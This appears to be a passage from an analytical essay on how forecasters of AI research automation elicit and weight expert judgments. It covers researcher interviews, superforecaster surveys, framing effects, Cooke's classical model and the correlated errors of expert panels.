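Longer interviews produce few parameter values, but they show how researchers think about automation. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) talked to eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. All expected coding, debugging and other engineering to drive automation over the next five years. Two expected AI to carry out experiments from plain-language instructions within that time, two expected only modest help, and four were in between. One considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

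Researchers could disagree even about a specific task. Owen asked what would happen if AI could replace one component of a language model and test the result. One researcher said this would automate 60% of their working time, and another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

The optimists' predictions have been more accurate so far. Less than two years after Owen published the interviews, AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code, although this doesn't prove that it could run whole experiments alone.

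Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former researchers at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two people clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

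Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 of these interviews, but it dominated Forethought's. The questions probably explain some of the difference. Forethought's imaginary company had almost unlimited labour, so the researchers had to look for some other limit, whereas Field and colleagues asked open questions about how automation would unfold.

Disagreement can also come from different ideas of what research is. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. They often talked past each other. Some imagined AI taking over a growing share of the work until nothing was left for people, while others thought research would keep creating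 new kinds of work that only people could do.

Both sides could explain away unwelcome evidence. If AI had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, one side would blame limited intelligence and the other would blame poor software tools. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute. Two researchers could both answer "5 times faster" and still disagree about what would happen next, so their reasons matter to a modeller as much as the number.

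### Recruitment, wording and incentives

Forethought found its five researchers through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. Field and colleagues searched more widely, inviting 182 researchers, including critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion, and asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. But only 14% accepted, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or professional connections. People who take automated AI research seriously are probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it, so recruitment is likely to raise estimates of the speedup.

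Small samples add large random error. Even if Forethought's five respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% interval for the average speedup would run from about 1.8 to 14.

The respondents also had to imagine conditions far outside their experience. In METR's 2025 trial, developers could not tell whether AI was speeding up or slowing down their own work. Estimating the effect of 900 times as much labour over several decades is much harder.

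Some of the questions were also ambiguous. Researchers told Forethought that a "bug" could be a coding error or an experiment that answered the wrong question. More seriously, the interviewers said the AI copies started with human-level abilities and asked about up to 30 years of progress, but didn't specify whether the copies would improve during that time. Someone who assumes they would improve has a reason to expect progress to speed up, while someone who assumes they wouldn't has a reason to expect it to slow as the easy discoveries run out. This may be why Researchers 1 and 4 gave such different answers.

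Researchers have incentives both to overstate and to play down the prospect of self-improving AI. Sceptics told Field and colleagues that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, and that people who strongly believed in it tended to leave universities for the companies. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked looking like a crackpot. Anonymous interviews reduce the pressure to give an acceptable answer, but they can't remove the influence of years spent working among people who share one view.

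Fear may also affect the answers. One of Forethought's interviewees was glad to hear that other people saw compute as a bottleneck, because an explosion driven by software alone sounded terrifying. The interviewee evidently heard this during the interview, so the five sets of answers may not be fully independent.

### Whether a small poll is better than none

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their polls are informal and small but consider them better than nothing. METR (2026) makes a similar case for its larger survey of technical workers, arguing that even flawed surveys can address some questions that would otherwise be intractable.

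The argument is convincing when respondents know something that the modeller doesn't. People who wait for chips every week have some idea of what they would lose with a tenth of the compute. Before seeing the answers about the best researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 instead of 6.25. Without the poll, they would have used that guess, which came from only two people.

The argument is weaker for the imaginary company with 900 times the labour, because the interviewees had no more experience of such a company than the modellers and much less time to think about it. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the modellers give a similar reason for not simply trusting experts' dates for artificial general intelligence: most experts don't seem to have thought much about forecasting it.

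A poll can also mislead a modeller who enters the median as a single value and forgets how few people produced it. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this risk by publishing the individual Slack answers, so readers can see that one person is counted twice. Asking about half or twice the compute would keep the questions closer to respondents' experience, but the modeller would then have to extrapolate much further to the conditions in a simulation.

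## Asking experts for parameters or for outcomes

To find out how much a shortage of chips would hold research back, a modeller could ask experts for the value of ρ, which is a parameter; for the speed of research with a tenth of the compute, which is an observable quantity that helps to determine ρ; or for the year in which AI will do all AI research, which is an outcome that experts can estimate without any model. The same people can give conflicting answers to different types of question, and in the best-documented case the answers differed by a factor of nine.

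### The case for observable quantities

Kadane and Wolfson (1998), in *Experiences in Elicitation*, distinguish structural elicitation, in which experts judge the parameters, from predictive elicitation, in which they judge data that the model could produce. The main argument for predictive questions is that subject experts seldom know what a parameter's scale means. An AI researcher can say something about how having fewer chips would affect their work, but probably has no opinion on whether ρ is -0.15 or -0.4, even though the two values imply very different ceilings on research input.

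Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) note in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions* that trying to elicit distributions in practice brings statisticians closer to the experts they work with, although sceptics doubt that anyone can or should turn opinions into probability distributions. For example, asking a researcher about a laboratory with fewer chips might reveal that they are thinking of theoretical work that needs hardly any.

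One parameter of the AI Futures Model is especially hard to judge directly: the time horizon that an AI system needs before it can replace a company's coders. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo wonders whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if someone had measured it well every six months. Kwa, who left time horizon out of METR's simpler model, suggests asking employees of AI companies about their researcher uplift and calculating the share of research tasks that AI can do:

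f = 1 - 1/uplift

The modeller still has to choose the right observable. In METR's survey of technical workers, the medians were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. Value is closer to researcher uplift, and using it gives an f of 29% to 50%, whereas using speed gives 67%.

### From an answer to a coefficient

Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgment that a tenth of the compute would leave research at 40% of its speed gives a simple example of the conversion. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power x, then:

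0.4 = (1/10)^x

x = log(0.4) / log(0.1) ≈ 0.4

The two numbers match by coincidence. An answer of 50% would give an x of 0.3, and an answer of 60% would give 0.22.

Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to know how fast a company would progress if its researchers thought 30 times as fast. In each hour of their own time, these researchers would have a thirtieth of the usual compute. With x = 0.4, they would get 26% as much done in that hour, so the company would progress 30 × 0.26, or about 7.7, times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland used 22% instead, which gives about 7.

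The AI Futures Model gets its compute and labour parameters the same way, by solving for the values that reproduce its makers' answers to questions of this type.

The solution depends on the equation. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives this warning about the general technique and recommends checking the model's structure as well. The table shows three versions of the constant-elasticity formula for research input. All of them reproduce the answer of 40%, ignoring any parallelization penalty:

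| ρ | Weight on compute | Speed with a thirtieth of the compute | Speed with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 26% | 64 times |
| -0.15 | 0.36 | 24% | 36 times |
| -0.4 | 0.29 | 22% | 15 times |

The three versions give nearly the same result for a laboratory with a thirtieth of the compute, but their results differ fourfold for one with 1,000 times the labour. An expert's answer is therefore most useful for conditions close to those the expert was asked about.

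Asking more questions than are needed to fit the equation can reveal that its form is wrong. For example, the Slack poll of AI safety researchers gives an x of 0.22 for the question about a tenth of the compute, but 0.07 for the question about ten times the compute. No single power of compute fits both answers, although with five or six respondents the difference could be chance.

The formula also has consequences that the expert may not accept. In all three versions, doubling both inputs doubles the speed. So if cutting compute to a tenth slows research to 40% of its usual speed, ten times the labour with the usual compute must make it 4 times as fast. A modeller could ask the expert what ten times the labour would do. If the expert said it would only double the speed, that would suggest that the formula needs a parallelization penalty, or that the expert had not thought the question through.

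### Breaking a question into parts

When a question is too big to answer directly, a modeller can break it into smaller ones and combine the answers. Each part may have its own data or experts, and the errors partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose that five factors multiply to give a speedup, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. But if an expert overestimates all five by a factor of 1.5, the product is too high by a factor of about 7.6.

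Kokotajlo and Lifland tried this for a company with superhuman AI researchers, which match the best human researcher but are 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the company's human staff. They estimated the speedup of software progress in three ways:

| Method | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the gains from debugging, smaller experiments, better taste and other sources | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
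| Start with faster researchers, then add copies and skill | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Adjust Forethought's interviews | 24 | 5 to 112 |

They rejected 417 because it felt too high, and settled on 25. But the same kind of list had given a speedup of 5.8 for a company with only superhuman coders, and there they kept a value of 5. They admit that the implausible 417 is a reason to think 5 may be too high as well. When experts accept a breakdown only if they like its result, the estimate depends mostly on their direct judgment of the outcome.

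The agreement between 26 and 24 is also less impressive than it looks. Both estimates include a factor of 2.5, taken from the same poll of eight people, for raising every researcher to the level of the best. The estimate of 26 also includes a penalty of about one half because identical AI researchers would share blind spots. The estimate of 24, which is based on interviews, leaves this penalty out, although Forethought had described copies of a company's whole staff, not of its best researcher. Applying it would reduce 24 to about 12.

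Forethought's interviews allow another check because the researchers interviewed estimated both the overall speedup and the separate gains behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that the separate gains multiplied to about 14 on average, while the direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5. They attribute the difference to the researchers being uncertain and having spent little time on the question.

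Part of the gap comes from comparing different quantities. The direct answer of 5 is for AI progress as a whole, half of which comes from growing training compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland double it to 10 to get a speedup for software alone. For such rough estimates, 10 is close to 14.

### Superforecasters and the biological anchors model

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Some of their questions were close to inputs of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, a 2020 forecast of when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' medians into the model:

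| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With these inputs, the model gave a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. But when the institute asked the superforecasters for this probability directly, their median answer was 3.75%.

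The superforecasters may have rejected the model, and Hadshar thinks they probably would not have accepted its assumptions. The tournament had no question about the model's most important input, the amount of compute that transformative AI requires, so Hadshar had to use Cotra's own estimate, which makes the 35% partly Cotra's opinion.

The definitions also differed. The model estimates when enough compute will be available, while the survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. AI could replace most workers without causing such growth. The survey defined artificial general intelligence more loosely, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation, and the superforecasters gave it a median probability of 13% by 2070. In ratio terms, using this definition closes about half of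 the gap.

A third possibility is that they never connected their answers. They gave 15% growth a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although the later deadline includes all the earlier years. The tournament's experts were even less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, at least some contradicted themselves.

The 35% and the 3.75% can still both be right. If transformative AI requires the compute in Cotra's model, they imply an 11% chance that it arrives by 2070 given that the compute is available by then. Some superforecasters may have believed this, but nobody asked them, so I wouldn't treat either number as their view of the model.

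Hadshar repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from the performance of language models instead of from biology. The superforecasters' inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and the experts' inputs gave 65%. The superforecasters' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress led to 35% in the first model and 53% in the second, mainly because the models differ in their other assumptions.

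The input forecasts soon proved too conservative. The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. One team had argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Computing power per dollar was also above the superforecasters' 90% interval by 2023, partly because their question concerned retail prices and large companies pay less. They forecast faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but slower progress than Epoch AI's historical estimate, in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months.

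Asking about observable quantities therefore doesn't guarantee good answers, but it can make bad ones quicker to detect. It took about a year to find out that the spending forecast was too low, while a forecast for 2070 can remain untested for decades. Correcting the inputs would raise the model's estimate above 35% and widen the gap with the direct answer.

Modellers' own forecasts can also differ from their models' outputs. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation. Lifland moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the April 2025 model's forecast, from December 2028 to 2030. He published both dates, so readers can see how much of his forecast comes from judgment outside the model.

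### Conditional questions

To answer a conditional question, people estimate the probability of an outcome if some earlier event happens. Their answers can show whether they disagree about the event or about its consequences. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions in a 2025 pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR defined this as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Participants also gave their probabilities on the assumption that AI had reached certain milestones by 2027. The medians were:

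| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition almost eliminated the disagreement. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. This suggests that the superforecasters had mainly doubted that AI would become so capable, and had less doubt that capable AI would speed up research.

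The experts' answers are harder to explain, because the condition hardly changed them. The experts may have already expected AI to reach this level, or thought that it made little difference. METR could distinguish these explanations by also asking how likely AI is to reach this level, and how likely faster progress is if it doesn't. METR could then check the answers for consistency, because these two probabilities and the conditional one together determine the unconditional probability.

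Neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed their forecasts much when asked to assume that AI beats people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

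Experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences for society. Experts gave medians above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, while superforecasters stayed below 0.5%. Most of this gap remained when they were asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The written explanations suggest that this was partly because experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on whether it did. METR calls the results only suggestive because the groups were small and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

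### How wording changes the answer

Large surveys reduce random error but don't remove the effect of a question's wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions to measure framing effects.

Some respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 or 50. Others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. Both questions concern the same distribution, so knowledge of AI can't explain the difference.

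Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so one would expect similar dates. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. The respondents who judged occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

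Grace and colleagues also projected a date by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it. Someone who has worked for 10 years and thinks the field has come a third of the way in that time would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for all tasks when asked directly, but far from the 93 years for all occupations. This supports the shorter estimate only weakly, because people who expect human-level AI soon may also believe that their field has come a long way.

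A modeller should ask different people the same question in at least two forms and treat the gap between the answers as part of the uncertainty. If one wording gives a speedup of 3 and another gives 6, a narrow interval around either number understates the uncertainty, even with thousands of respondents.

Estimates of rare events are even more sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when respondents answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

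The institute later had a different problem with LEAP, its panel of AI experts. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

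A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose an expert sees a 51% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of so little progress that nobody would. The expert could answer 100%, the most likely share, or 51%, the average share. After critics pointed out the problem, the institute changed its report in December 2025 to describe the answers as predicted votes.

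## Structured elicitation and the weighting of experts

Even when a question is well chosen, experts tend to stay close to the first number they consider (anchoring), give ranges that are too narrow (overconfidence) and defer to senior or talkative colleagues. Analysts in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology use formal protocols to limit these errors. The informal polls behind AI 2027 did not follow such a protocol.

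### Four protocols

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts read the same briefing, and each independently writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stabilize. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

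In the Delphi method, experts first work alone, which keeps them from anchoring on a colleague's number, and anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members. But the summary of the group's answers can itself become an anchor, and Delphi has no specific remedy for overconfidence. A medical study, *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, criticises Delphi for trying to eliminate uncertainty by forcing agreement.

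Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan designed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) for meetings with a trained facilitator. Each expert privately writes down lower and upper limits that almost certainly contain the value, then a median, then quartiles. Starting with the limits makes people consider extremes before they settle on a central number. The facilitator shows everyone's distributions, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. The group can thus give a joint answer without anyone giving up their own view, but a persuasive speaker can still sway the meeting.

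The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also includes a discussion but does not require agreement. Experts estimate alone, discuss the results and revise their estimates privately, and the analyst then combines them. To reduce overconfidence, the analyst asks for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the limits. If an expert gives limits of 2 and 6, a best guess of 4 and a confidence of 60%, the analyst can stretch the range by 90/60 to get a rough 90% interval of 1 to 7.

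Roger Cooke's classical model, the fourth protocol, tests the experts. They usually answer separately, so nobody dominates. The model gives less weight to people whose answers show anchoring or overconfidence, but it does not correct these biases.

### How Cooke's model scores experts

Before the real questions, experts answer seed questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each one, an expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

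The calibration score measures how well the results match those percentages. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

T = 2N · Σ s · ln(s/p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

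The information score rewards narrow distributions:

information = average over the questions of Σ p · ln(p/w)

Here w is the share of the question's range that a bin covers. The range runs from the lowest to the highest of the experts' values and the true answer, extended by 10% on each side.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

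Suppose three AI researchers answer ten seed questions before estimating how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute. Their 90% intervals cover a half, a quarter and a tenth of the range, with the median in the middle:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 49% |
| Moderate | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 47% |
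| Bold | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.014 | 1.8 | 0.025 | 4% |

For the bold expert, the calculation is:

T = 20 × [0.2 · ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.05)] = 10.6

Half of the true answers fell outside the bold expert's 90% intervals, when only about one in ten should have. The bold expert has 4.5 times the cautious expert's information score, but a calibration score about one-sixtieth as high. With equal weights, the bold expert would supply a third of the final distribution.

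The weights are sensitive to single questions. If one of the two answers below the moderate expert's range had fallen just inside it, that expert's calibration score would be 0.71 and their weight would be 66%.

The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

The last step is to average the experts' probabilities, not their percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts with 90% intervals of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives an interval of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely, while averaging the probabilities keeps most of the probability in the two experts' original ranges.

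### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights naturally do well on the questions used to calculate them, so a fair test requires other questions. Because the true values of the quantities an expert study is meant to estimate seldom become known, researchers calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. They also summarise an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and co-authors, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the set to 49 studies:

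| Analysis | Studies | Performance weights did better | Typical ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggstaff and co-authors | 62 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

The ratio compares the product of calibration and information under the two kinds of weights. The three analyses share many studies, so they are not independent confirmations. Eggstaff and co-authors also averaged over every possible way of splitting the questions. The comparable ratio for the 33 newer studies is only 1.32, down from 3.36 on the questions that set the weights.

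The gain from performance weighting comes entirely from narrower distributions. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on unseen questions was 0.54 with equal weights and 0.43 with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of calibration modest relative to the additional information, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% interval. The trade-off is good for someone who needs a precise estimate, but less attractive for a simulation of AI progress, where the greater danger is a range that excludes the true value.

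Asking experts for whole distributions improved single best estimates more than weighting the experts by performance did. The median of an equally weighted distribution was 46% better than the average of the experts' medians. The median of a performance-weighted distribution was 65% better than that average, or about 13% better than the equally weighted median.

Early critics found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, predicted it with weights from the others, and found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

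Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question biases the test. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts deserve equal weight. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so their combined forecast gives the removed tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. The objection is sound and explains why the early tests were too harsh. Still, Cooke is an author of both newer analyses in the table, and both use the same kind of score to evaluate his method that the method uses to set the weights.

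Another criticism is that ten seed questions are too few. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel. Performance varied far more in the real panels than in the scrambled ones. This shows that some experts are better than others, but not that ten questions can identify them reliably.

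In Calleo's simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions, performance weights without a cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the best-scoring cut-off, the change ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. Keeping the weaker experts at a low weight was safer than relying on the one or two who did best on the seed questions.

### SaferAI's experts and their stand-ins

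The nonprofit SaferAI has used structured elicitation to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a pilot in which two panels estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with increasingly capable AI systems. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points, although both answered the same questions. A structured protocol can improve how experts work together, but their estimates still depend on which experts are on the panel.

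Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) followed with nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For the model of a ransomware attack on a smaller company, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a two-round IDEA study, and nine accepted. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates from each expert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's approach, estimates that a single risk model takes up to a month of part-time work.

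The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline figure and gave an estimate three times lower. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some took disagreement into account far more than others. This correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. The experts did simple calibration exercises, but the model weights them all equally.

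To cover the other risk models, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity specialists. For the ransomware attack, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and it gave narrower ranges. The risk model multiplies these estimates together, which compounds the gaps, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

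Lorenz and Fritz also tested language models on questions with known answers, because agreement with people is weak evidence of accuracy when the people may be wrong. They had panels of five simulated experts predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The predictions of the two leading models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98. But the ranges the panellists gave as plausible contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases.

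The high correlations also depended on familiar information. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to between -0.40 and 0.30. A modeller who asks a language model about a fully automated laboratory has a similar problem, because there is no record of comparable laboratories. Simulated panels differed most from human panels on long-range forecasts and open-ended quantities, which are common in simulations of AI progress.

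When one language model simulates a panel of experts, the spread of their answers is a poor guide to uncertainty, and adding more simulated experts does not solve this. In one comparison, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart before feedback and 0.5 points apart after it. Switching to another model changed the answers by 4.4 points even after feedback.

Language models are more useful for testing questions before people answer them. In a ransomware study, most of the simulated experts gave ransom estimates that were too low. Their written reasoning showed that the ambiguous question had led them to include victims who pay nothing in the average. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A modeller could find such a problem in an afternoon, before taking a month of the experts' time.

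### Seed questions for automated research

*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease, describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when experts respond but becomes known later. Experts should be able to give a range that contains the answer, even if they don't know the value itself. Questions about AI benchmarks and company revenues fit this description, and a record of such forecasts already exists.

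Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
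| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks but expected only about half of the actual revenue. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

Forecasters who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected this later. The second group scored slightly better on these questions, but the difference was not statistically significant, so weighting the forecasters by performance would have favoured neither side. However, the test covered a narrow range of opinion, because 90% of the respondents expected such machines by 2040.

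People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about what follows from them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. We can't use benchmark questions to determine who is right about what such AI would do.

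Benchmark results also tend to rise together, so ten of them provide less evidence of an expert's calibration than ten unrelated questions. An expert who misjudges the general pace of AI progress may miss on every benchmark and look badly calibrated because of a single mistake. Calleo examined three studies in which the same indicators recurred across regions and periods, and estimated that their 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much evidence as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions provides no more evidence than about 15 independent ones.

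Better seed questions would ask about the effects of changing research inputs. Before a company runs the experiment, its researchers could predict:

- how much of an improvement found in a small model will remain in one 100 times larger
- how much a project will slow down if it loses half its chips for a month
- how much faster 100 AI agents will solve a problem than 10

Seed questions about company experiments, such as the effect of halving compute, would be answered within weeks and bear directly on σ and λ. But an expert who predicts these results well may know little about a laboratory with 900 times the labour. Until companies have run many such experiments, weighting experts equally is the better default. Modellers should also publish how often the experts' 90% intervals contained the answer, because even a few seed questions can show that a whole panel is overconfident.

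## Errors shared between experts and between models

Averaging experts' answers cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but leaves the errors they have in common. When 421 people forecast AI companies' revenue for the end of 2025, their median answer was about half the true figure, and asking another 421 people like them would hardly have helped. Models can share errors too, because modellers often take parameter values from one another.

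### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of c. If c is 0, one expert's error reveals nothing about another's. If c is 1, they all make the same error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that such a panel is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent experts:

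effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n-1) · c)

The formula for the effective number comes from comparing the error variances of two averages. If each error has variance s², the average of the panel's n estimates has error variance s² · (1 + (n-1) · c) / n, and the average of m independent estimates has error variance s²/m. The effective number is the value of m that makes these two variances equal.

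If the correlation between experts' errors is c = 0.5, eight experts are worth 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A panel of any size with this correlation is worth at most two independent experts, because half the variance of each error is common to everyone and averaging can't reduce it.

| Number of experts | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
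| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

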